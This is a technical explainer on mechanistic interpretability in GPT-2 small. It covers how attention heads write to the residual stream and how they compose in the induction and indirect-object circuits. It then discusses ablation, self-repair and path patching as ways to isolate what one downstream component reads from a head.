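# Removing only the part of an attention head's output that one downstream component reads

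## How attention heads write to and read from the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these components compute together from a model's weights and internal activations.

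Researchers often delete an attention head's output and measure how the model's predictions change. But many later components take that output vector as input and respond to different parts of it, so deleting it disturbs them all. A narrower experiment is to delete only the part that one chosen component reads. Defining that part takes a little linear algebra, starting with how a transformer stores its intermediate results.

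### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research runs, that vector has 768 entries. Each component then reads the current vector at a position, computes something, and adds its result back. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes out the sum that reaches a given layer at position i:

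x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + Σ_c Δ_c(i)

Here emb(t_i) is the token's embedding, pos(i) is a vector that encodes its position, and Δ_c(i) is what the earlier component c added to the stream at that position. The equation is exact, so a researcher can subtract one component's contribution and know what remains in the stream at that point. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

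A 768-dimensional residual stream can carry many pieces of information at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can send different information to different components by writing it to different subspaces, where it stays until a later component removes it. They also note that the stream has no privileged basis, so rotating it along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour. The part of a vector that a component reads is therefore defined by a set of directions, and selecting individual coordinates will not generally isolate it.

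### What one head computes

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Every head has four weight matrices: query (W_Q), key (W_K), value (W_V) and output (W_O). The residual stream at each position is a column vector x, and a head works as follows.

1. At every position j it computes a query q_j = W_Q x_j, a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j. Each has d_head entries, 64 in GPT-2 small.
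2. At position i it takes the dot product of q_i with the key at each position up to and including i. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights A_ij, which sum to one.
3. It averages the values with those weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
4. It multiplies the result by the output matrix, h_i = W_O r_i, and adds the 768 entries of h_i to the stream at position i.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 combine into h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K (implementations also divide the scores by a constant). W_QK determines which positions the head reads from, and W_OV determines what it copies from them. Textbooks usually describe a layer's heads as sharing one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into blocks, running each head separately and adding the results gives the same answer, so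 we can speak of one head's output h.

The output matrix has 768 rows and 64 columns, so a head's output h is always a weighted sum of the same 64 columns. It therefore stays inside a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, a twelfth of the stream, which limits how much one head can transmit. Some heads still have to share dimensions, because the model has 144 heads and 144 × 64 is 9,216, twelve times the width of the stream, before counting any MLP.

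Notation varies between papers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, also write W_OV = W_O W_V, but they store the query and key matrices transposed, so W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ. Wang's 2026 preprint stores all four matrices as 768 × 64, so W_OV = W_O W_Vᵀ. Other papers and code libraries treat the stream as a row vector and multiply from the right, so a head applies x W_V W_O. Converting this to column vectors requires transposing every matrix and reversing the order of the product. Under the row convention, a head writes to the row space of W_O rather than its column space, which is easy to get wrong when building a projection.

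### What can read a head's output

We call the head under study the writer and the later component the reader. Every reader first multiplies the residual stream vector h by its read matrix R. Each entry of Rh is the dot product of h with one row of R, so any part of h orthogonal to all the rows contributes nothing to Rh. The read subspace is the span of these rows.

| Reader | Read matrix R | Shape in GPT-2 small | Most dimensions it can read | What it determines |
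|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query of a later head | W_Q | 64 × 768 | 64 | Which positions the head attends to from here |
| Key of a later head | W_K | 64 × 768 | 64 | How strongly this position attracts attention |
| Value of a later head | W_V | 64 × 768 | 64 | What the head carries away from here |
| MLP | W_I | 3,072 × 768 | 768 | How strongly each neuron activates |
| Unembedding | W_U | about 50,000 × 768 | 768 | The logits |

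A query, key or value reads a subspace of at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. A vector pointing in a random direction would have on average only a twelfth of its squared length inside a 64-dimensional subspace. An MLP or the unembedding, however, may read all 768 dimensions. For those components, removing only the part that is read may mean removing the head's whole output, unless the researcher picks a narrower reader, such as a single neuron or the difference between two logits, each of which reads one direction.

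GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before each read. It subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights and a bias. Elhage and colleagues observe that everything except the division is a fixed affine map that can be folded into the neighbouring weights, so R includes it here. The division depends on the whole stream vector, so deleting something outside a reader's subspace can still rescale what the reader receives.

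### Three kinds of composition, and the induction circuit

When a later head reads what an earlier head wrote, the two compose. Elhage and colleagues distinguish query, key and value composition by which of the later head's inputs is involved. The effective connection is the matrix product W_Q W_OV, W_K W_OV or W_V W_OV, where the left factor comes from the later head and W_OV from the earlier one. The composition score estimates the strength of this connection from the weights.

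Query and key composition change where the reading head attends, and their effect passes through the softmax. Value composition changes what the reading head moves but not where it attends. If the attention weights stay fixed, two heads linked by value composition behave like a single "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns and whose W_OV is the product of their W_OV matrices. To change a query, the writing head must write at the position the reading head attends from, and to change a key or value, it must write at a position the reading head attends to.

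The best-known case of key composition is the induction circuit, a pair of heads that lets a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the same text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, the likely next word is "sat". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward, so the residual stream at "sat" also contains information about "cat". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "cat" forms a query that matches keys built from "cat". The key at "sat" includes the copied information, so the induction head attends to "sat" and raises its logit. Without the previous-token head's output in that key, the induction head could not find "sat" this way.

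Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour instead of its weights. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict them from ordinary knowledge of which words go together. Their larger hypothesis, that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to use its context, has strong causal support in small attention-only models and mainly correlational support in large ones. The circuit may involve more than two heads. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, a corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

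### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Query and value composition both appear in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for indirect-object identification (IOI). The model has to supply the next word of a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A simple procedure works: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, output the one left over. The researchers found 26 heads that together do most of this, and three groups correspond to the three steps. (The notation 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.)

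The duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, along with its position.

The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), where S stands for the subject, John, act at the last token of the prompt. They attend mostly to the second "John" and pick up the duplicate-token heads' signal through their own values. They write into the queries of the name-mover heads, which steers those heads' attention away from "John".

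The name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at the last token. They attend to "Mary" with an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy the name into the output. The unembedding reads what these heads write.

The S-inhibition heads are the most instructive of these for removing part of an output, because their output carries two signals even though it is aimed at one group of downstream components. Wang and colleagues found that one signal identifies the name to avoid and the other identifies the position to avoid. When they inverted or scrambled each signal in turn, the position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal.

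The remaining groups of heads have supporting roles. Previous-token heads (mainly 2.2 and 4.11) and induction heads (including 5.5 and 6.9) give the S-inhibition heads another signal about the repeated name, so this circuit includes the induction circuit but uses it somewhat differently. Wang's 2026 preprint, which relies only on weights, also ranks 4.11 as the strongest key-composition writer into every induction head in GPT-2 small. Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Backup name movers take over when the ordinary ones are missing.

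### Ablation, patching and the logit difference

Evidence for roles like these comes largely from interventions on a running model. The general method is activation patching, which overwrites one internal activation with a different value and lets the later layers compute from the altered state. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The clean run stores the activations from the original prompt. The corrupted run changes a key token in the prompt, for instance so that Mary gives the drink and the answer becomes John. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the clean run. If the clean answer returns, that component carries information the answer depends on.

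The patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the two directions denoising (restoring a clean activation) and noising (inserting a corrupted one), and warn that they are not symmetric. Suppose a component works only when it receives input from both A and B. Restoring A alone does not recover the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either input is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, and corrupting A alone does not break it. Denoising therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient to recover a behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour needs it.

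Ablation means removing a component's contribution, and it fits the same scheme once one specifies what goes in the gap.

- Zero ablation replaces the head's output h with the zero vector.
- Mean ablation replaces h with its average over some reference set of texts.
- Resample ablation replaces h with its value on another input, which makes it the same operation as noising.

Zero, mean and resample ablation each remove something different. Zero ablation sets a head's output to an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues found it noisy, and they suggest that later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference set, so what it removes depends on the choice of set. The IOI circuit uses the fact that a name is repeated, and averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved that information, so Wang and colleagues averaged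 over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Resample ablation removes only what differs between two prompts.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, which can give misleading results. When Zhang and Nanda did this on the IOI task, head 0.10 appeared to harm performance, even though it helps detect the repeated name on clean prompts. They suspect that the noise pushed the model into states that never occur on real text.

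All of these interventions change what every later component receives from the head; path patching, a refinement, confines the change to one chosen reader.

Most of this work measures effects with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one. For the example sentence, it is logit(Mary) − logit(John). Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 IOI prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. When they mean-ablated everything outside their circuit, 87% of that difference remained. Their account still has gaps, since a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

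The measure suits a stream that is a sum. Apart from the final layer normalisation, the logit difference is the dot product of the stream with one fixed direction, the row of W_U for "Mary" minus the row for "John". Each component therefore adds its own amount to the total, and anything that raises both names equally cancels out. Probabilities lack this property: according to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. For patching experiments Zhang and Nanda rescale the result as

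(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

so that 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour in full.

However, the logit difference can grow even when a patch only damages the model. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong name, so a patch that pulls all the model's predictions towards uniform lowers that name's logit and looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two names' logits separately.

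## The case for removing a whole head, and what it leaves mixed together

Deleting a whole head is the standard ablation for good reasons. It removes one exactly defined term, the head's output h, from the residual stream, with no subspace to choose and nothing to train. It takes about one forward pass per head on each batch of text. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with controls, in 199 seconds on one processor without a GPU. The effect of deleting the whole head also serves as a reference value for narrower interventions.

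### Heads as units

The practice of removing whole heads predates most work on circuits. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a mask variable and set the masks to zero one at a time. They did this in an English-to-French translation model and in BERT, an early language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model's encoder has 96 self-attention heads, and removing a single one changed translation quality significantly in only 8 cases, half of which were improvements.

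The researchers could also remove several heads at once, deleting about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. They concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model. A small effect from removing a head means that the remaining components can do without it on that test, but the head may still contribute a good deal when it is present.

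A more recent method treats heads as units but studies them together. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply the output of every head in a Llama 3 model by a gate between 0 and 1. They freeze the model and train only the gates to make it predict the text of a chosen dataset as well as possible. This loses the advantage of needing no training, but fitting one parameter per head takes only minutes, even in models with billions of parameters.

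A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or may make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 (giving G⁺) and once with a slight push towards 0 (giving G⁻).

| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: helps with the task | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering: harms performance | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
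| Irrelevant: makes no difference | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

They fitted gates for mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with ten random seeds each. The scores predicted the effects of ablation. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the probability of the target text, switching off interfering heads raised it, and switching off irrelevant heads made little difference. Heads that activation patching had identified as important received higher facilitation scores than other heads.

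Gating can separate two abilities. In one experiment, researchers trained gates to destroy a model's ability to follow written instructions while preserving its ability to infer a task from examples. On a task left out of training, turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. The reverse experiment separated them less well, because accuracy with examples fell to 0% but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21%.

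Whole heads are often a useful unit, but the same experiments found few heads with a fixed role. On the syntax task in the 8-billion-parameter model, 68.5% of heads counted as facilitating for at least one seed, but only 1.4% did for all ten seeds. Roles were steadier in mathematics, where the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain overlapping sub-circuits, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Another possible explanation is that different sub-circuits use different parts of the same head's output. A single gate scales all those parts together, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

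### What the single number adds together

A short calculation shows what a whole-head ablation measures. Let L be the measured quantity, such as the logit difference, and let g be its gradient with respect to the head's output h. Removing h changes L by approximately −g·h. Every route from the head to the model's output starts at some first reader, so g is a sum of one gradient g_r per reader r. If we hold the layer-normalisation divisor fixed, reader r depends on h only through R_r h. Its gradient g_r must then lie in its read subspace, and

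ΔL ≈ −Σ_r g_r · h = −Σ_r g_r · P_r h

where P_r is the orthogonal projection onto that subspace. Each term is the effect of one channel. The ablation gives only their total, and for large changes even this neat sum fails, because softmaxes and MLPs are nonlinear.

When the readers' terms are added, those with opposite signs cancel. Michel and colleagues met a similar problem when ranking heads for pruning. Their importance score averages |h·g| over many texts, with the loss as L, and they found the absolute value crucial because large positive and negative contributions on different texts would otherwise cancel. However, they take the absolute value after adding the readers' terms, so a head that helps through one reader and does equal harm through another on the same text still scores zero on that text.

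The sum also combines direct and indirect effects. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) separate them using definitions from causal inference. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when every later component is recomputed. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original values, so the ablation reaches the unembedding only through the residual stream. The indirect effect is the change when the ablated component is restored but the later components keep their post-ablation values.

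In the IOI circuit, name movers act mainly by the direct route and S-inhibition heads by an indirect one. Ablating either kind of head lowers the logit difference, and we can't tell from the size of the drop which route the head used.

### Several functions inside head 9.6

Even a single name mover head may do more than copy names. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small into smaller parts using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of terms that each respond to one input direction and produce one output direction. They decomposed W_QK and W_OV for every head, with the biases included in the matrices, and numbered the directions from the largest singular value to the smallest.

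To find the directions that matter for a task, they trained a mask for each direction, with a value between 0 and 1. When the mask for a direction in a head's output or an MLP is 0, that direction takes its value from a corrupted prompt, which amounts to resample ablation of that direction alone. The training objective rewards predictions close to the original model's and penalises every direction kept. On the IOI task, the masks kept about 9% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70.

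Several directions in head 9.6 had high mask values, and the researchers described them by examining which tokens activate them. The first direction responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the opening token of a text than to later tokens. The seventh separates names, with an average activation of +3.52, from words for actions, with an average of −4.44. The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. For example, "Kevin" scored 5.22 at its first mention and 2.07 when it appeared again.

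This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the head has several functions. Singular value decomposition always produces orthogonal directions, so their orthogonality doesn't show that the model uses them separately. Token activations show what a direction responds to, but not what would go wrong if it were removed, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established each direction's causal role. They do have causal evidence from another task, where changing the activation along single directions switched the model's prediction between "he" and "she". It is unclear whether different later components read each of head 9.6's directions. A single head may also be too small a unit, since some methods find parameter components that span several heads.

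### Self-repair after an ablation

A whole-head ablation can also show a small effect because the rest of the model compensates for the missing head, which is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup name movers had taken over. The researchers defined these as the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal. Four already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The other four were more varied, and one normally copied the wrong name.

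Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy. McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They ablated whole attention layers, not single heads, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. In some cases a later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when middle layers were ablated, and there they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

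Single heads show the effect on ordinary text too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families and measured

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit directly, but removing it costs the model only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

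Rushing and Nanda found that repair is usually incomplete and varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeds the original effect, so the model does better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicts the result of ablation. They think ablation can still find the main parts of a circuit, because a few heads matter far more than the others and stand out even after losing much of their measured effect. It is more likely to mislead about borderline heads.

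Part of the repair involves no other head or MLP. The divisor in the final layer normalisation, or scale S, grows with the length of the stream vector, so removing a head can reduce it to a smaller value S′. Every remaining contribution then grows by the factor S/S′. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it but this normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

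If the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the scale ratio is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Across many layers, the researchers estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they consider this figure rough because the ratio is unreliable on individual tokens.

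Much of the remainder comes from components that stop cancelling part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit changes by only 0.3x. The two contributions were already partly cancelling before the ablation, so nothing has taken over the head's job. The ablation correctly measures the net effect but doesn't separate the two contributions. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often account for a large share of this kind of repair, and that the neurons involved differ between prompts.

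### Zero ablation and unfamiliar states

The choice of replacement also affects self-repair. Rushing and Nanda compared the three usual ablations of one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head could raise the correct logit even where that head had been helping.

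Zeroing a head can create an internal state that no input text would produce. The model never learned to handle such states, so some of the measured effect may come from the strange state rather than the missing information. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation scale at its original value while ablating. They also recommend path patching instead of replacing a head's output everywhere. The concern applies to Michel and colleagues, who used zeros, and to Nam and colleagues, whose gates scale outputs towards zero. It also applies to setting a projection Ph to zero, though the disturbance will often be smaller.

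### Whether removing less avoids the repair

None of these studies tested whether a smaller deletion provokes less self-repair. McGrath and colleagues name individual heads and directions in activation space as the next things to examine, and Rushing and Nanda studied whole heads but nothing smaller. Whether the known mechanisms would produce less self-repair depends on which part of the output is removed.

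Rushing and Nanda suggest that the normalisation scale shrinks when a helpful head is removed because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream. Removing only a part that is nearly orthogonal to the stream would hardly change the scale, but removing the part that aligns with the stream could shrink it about as much as removing the whole head. Freezing the scale is therefore a more dependable way to prevent this change than removing less of the head's output.

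Backup heads are harder to predict because no one has identified everything they respond to. Rushing and Nanda speculate that a head that has completed a task also writes a signal that the task is done, and that later heads act when this signal is missing. If so, removing the answer but leaving the signal would not activate the backup heads. They found some support in a GPT-2 medium head whose direct effect falls when they add its output back into its input. They also observed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. If that holds, a narrower intervention on the induction circuit would have less self-repair to avoid.

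More recent work shows that later layers treat different subspaces differently. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models running without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match, cancelling some directions almost completely and reinforcing a smaller set.

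A head's output could lie partly in directions that the next layer cancels and partly in directions that it reinforces. Deleting the cancelled part should barely change the final residual stream, while deleting the reinforced part should change it by more than that part's own size. Patrawala and colleagues measured whole layers, however, and found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model in which researchers mapped the IOI circuit. Their results give a reason to expect self-repair to depend on direction, but they don't show that projecting out the subspace one component reads avoids self-repair.

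### An audit of single-head ablation

Whole-head ablation is simple, but code for it can also remove the wrong values. In a preprint dated October 2026, Huang describes an existing implementation with this error. GPT-2's code multiplies the results of a layer's 12 heads by one shared output matrix, and the faulty implementation zeroed a block of 64 entries after that multiplication. By then every entry contains contributions from all 12 heads, so the code deleted 64 coordinates of the layer's combined output and left most of the intended head's contribution in place. The correct method zeroes the head's 64 entries before the multiplication.

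Huang compared the two methods on a copying task that requires induction, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods correlated at r = 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. An intervention that never isolated a head can therefore still produce an ordinary-looking ranking of heads.

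Accuracy can also hide an ablation's effects. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. On a set of addition problems it got 0.0%, so accuracy could not fall further. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can still change in both situations.

With the corrected code, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units). The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws reached 0.412, so p = 0.001, the smallest value the test could produce. The effect therefore recurs on new examples, and most heads don't have it.

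It is much less certain whether the five heads do anything specific to copying. Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying and compared the difference with that of random heads. The first run gave p = 0.078, and a larger rerun, planned in advance with 500 examples, gave p = 0.274. The heads passed this test in DistilGPT2, at p = 0.001. Huang does not claim that they carry out induction, and notes that the study used only zero ablation and did not check the results using means or resampled values.

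Removing these heads could plausibly disrupt the model in general, because four of the five are in the first two layers (0.0, 0.7, 0.10 and 1.3). The fifth is 11.0. Nearly the whole network can read the output of heads that early, so removing one may damage both copying and addition through many unrelated channels. Better controls can show that an effect is not specific to a task, but finding the channel responsible requires an intervention that can target each of the head's readers separately.

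## Path patching: cutting the connection between one head and one reader

Path patching changes what one reader receives from one writer without changing what any other component receives from that writer. It tests the connection between two components rather than either component as a whole. If we draw the model as a graph, heads and MLPs are the nodes and these connections are the edges.

Testing whole components instead of individual edges can greatly change how accurate a circuit appears. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find the edges that five Pythia models need for a copying task, which gave them 75 circuits. They tested each circuit once with only the selected edges and once with every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. The second test, which is close to how most circuit studies test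 their results, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In such cases, most of the accuracy came from edges that the search had discarded, which a list of important heads would not have revealed.

### The four forward passes

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the IOI circuit. The method needs an original prompt, a second prompt without the information of interest, a writer and one or more readers. For IOI, the second prompt uses the same sentence template with three unrelated names. The model then runs four times.

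1. Pass A runs the second prompt and stores every activation.
2. Pass B runs the original prompt and stores every activation.
3. Pass C runs the original prompt again, but with the writer's output from pass A. All other heads keep their outputs from pass B, while MLPs and layer normalisations recompute. The researcher records what the reader now computes from the stream, such as its query.
4. Pass D runs the original prompt once more and inserts the recorded query. Everything after the reader recomputes normally. The writer has its original output again, so its other readers receive what they would have received anyway.

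The effect of the connection is the change in logit difference between pass D and the unmodified model. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Pass C freezes the other heads because a writer can also affect a reader through heads in between. Head 7.3, for instance, could change the output of 8.6, which could then change the query of 9.9. Freezing 8.6 blocks that route. In pass D the heads are no longer frozen, so the result includes how later layers respond to the altered query, including any self-repair.

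### Routes through MLPs

Because MLPs recompute in pass C, the method also includes routes that run from the writer through one or more MLPs to the reader. The MLPs of layers 7, 8 and 9 are between head 7.3 and the query of head 10.0. A signal can pass through any subset of the three, so there are eight routes, only one of which avoids every MLP. Wang and colleagues call the combined effect of these routes a direct effect, whereas McGrath and colleagues use the same term for an effect that excludes MLPs.

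A researcher can exclude these routes by freezing the MLPs in pass C at their outputs from pass B. If the researcher also freezes the layer-normalisation divisor, the reader's input changes by exactly R(h_new − h_orig), which depends only on the part of the difference inside the read subspace. This no longer holds if the MLPs are left free, because an MLP can respond to a part of h outside the read subspace and write output inside it.

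These routes may well matter for IOI. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any one MLP after the first layer, but could not do it at all when they removed all of them. They left the MLPs' role for later work.

### From the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting with the final residual stream as the reader. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 into it sharply lowered the logit difference, which identified them as the name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 into it raised the logit difference.

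They then asked which earlier heads influence the name movers. They set aside the values because name movers seem to copy whatever they attend to. They also set aside the keys because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task, which left the queries at the last token. Patching the paths into those queries significantly lowered the logit difference for four heads, the S-inhibition heads.

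When the researchers patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John", their attention to "Mary" fell below its usual 0.59, and the logit difference fell below 3.56. The intervention was at the last token, and information in GPT-2 moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the keys and values at the two names did not change. The shift in attention therefore came from the queries.

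Path patching can also separate two effects of one head. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the correct answer through the S-inhibition heads' values. When Wang and colleagues patched connections into the S-inhibition heads' keys instead, 0.1 and 3.0 appeared to have the opposite effect. Ablating either duplicate-token head would add the two effects together. Path patching also helped decide between two versions of the induction mechanism. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 affected the task through the induction heads' keys, but no head had a significant effect through their queries.

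A large effect through a path doesn't show that only the chosen writers use that path. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of how cues in a prompt sway a model's choice of answer, intervened on three random heads from the same layers as a control. This also reversed some answers, and freezing the later heads on the proposed path removed most of that effect, so the later heads were passing on the effects of other heads too.

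### Testing a list of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one connection to any set of paths between a network's input and its output. Each hypothesis in their framework is a list of paths that are supposed to account for a behaviour on a given set of inputs. To test it, they corrupt every path not on the list and check whether the output stays the same.

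Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running total. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Suppose we think that f₁ makes no use of what f₀ writes. We can feed a different input to that path alone:

f₁(f₀(x_new) + x_orig) + f₀(x_orig) + x_orig

If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. For larger networks, the researchers duplicate every shared part of the graph until each path has its own copy of the input. They give the original input to the listed paths and the new input to all the others.

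The score comes from two averages. The average unexplained effect (AUE) is the mean difference between the patched output and the original output. The average total effect (ATE) is the same quantity when every path receives the new input. The proportion explained is

1 − AUE / ATE

A list scores 100% if it preserves the output on every example and 0% if it does no better than an empty list. The score can be negative, because corrupting only some paths can disturb the output more than corrupting all of them.

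### How much of induction the standard account explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Head 0.0 attends to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads. They measured the absolute change in loss at every token of ordinary web text. On their scale, 0% is the result of corrupting every path through the two induction heads, which changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token.

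Their first hypothesis was the textbook induction circuit, in which an induction head's query depends only on the current token and its value only on the token it copies, both read directly from the embedding. Its key depends only on head 0.0's output. They tested each restriction separately and then all together, and added paths in three stages.

| Paths allowed into the induction heads | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
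|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Also what any first-layer head copies from the expected token | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Also a window of three tokens for queries and keys | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Also the token at the key's own position, for head 1.5 | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The textbook circuit explains just over a quarter of what these heads do. The first addition helped because several first-layer heads attend to their own position and so write a transformed copy of the token, which the induction heads can read in addition to the embedding. This addition did little for the keys. Another first-layer head, 0.6, attends to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a sequence of two or three tokens instead of one. Allowing for this raised the score for queries and keys together from 52.5% to 59.5%.

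The researchers made the last addition after looking at individual tokens. The patched model did worse than the original on words like "Newport" that had appeared earlier in the text, even where no sequence was repeating. They propose that head 1.5 also has a simpler behavior, copying words that tend to recur. The third-stage hypothesis left about 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, compared with 54% on tokens that repeat an earlier word.

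A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but the list may be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any list containing a bare majority would score 100%, even though the other components also contribute. The final score of 73.5% also required many more paths than the textbook circuit, so part of the improvement comes from claiming that fewer paths are unimportant.

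### Cost and automation

Path patching takes a lot of compute because every connection needs its own run. Up to 120 heads, those in layers 0 to 9, can write to the name movers' queries. Each head needs a pass C and a pass D, so with the two stored passes, the search takes up to 242 forward passes for each pair of prompts. It must then be repeated for the next set of readers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 small at around 10,000.

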